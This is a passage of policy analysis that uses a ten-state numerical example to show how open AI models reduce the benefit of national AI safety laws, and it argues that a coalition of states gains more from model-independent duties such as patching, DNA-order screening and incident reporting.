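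The ten-state example shows how the two losses combine. Each state's safety law costs it 3 units and lowers the harm to every state by 1, so a state joins if the access premium is more than 2. If open models let half of the harmful activity escape these laws, each law lowers the harm to every state by only 0.5 units, and the premium a state requires rises to 2.5. The same open models also cut the actual premium from 5 units to 1.

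All ten states would still be better off if they all passed the law, because each would give up 3 units and gain 5. But if open models made the laws so much less effective that each law reduced the harm to each state by less than 0.3 units, every state would gain less from the ten laws than it gave up. The club would then have no reason to ask for this law, however much leverage it had.

Some duties hold their value better because they work whichever model an attacker uses. Hospitals that install security patches quickly are harder to break into with any model, and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whether the customer had help from Claude, GLM or a textbook. Incident reports can also warn other states about attacks that used open models. As open models improve, a club would do better to ask for more duties like these and fewer rules that bind only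 the developers and users of its own models.
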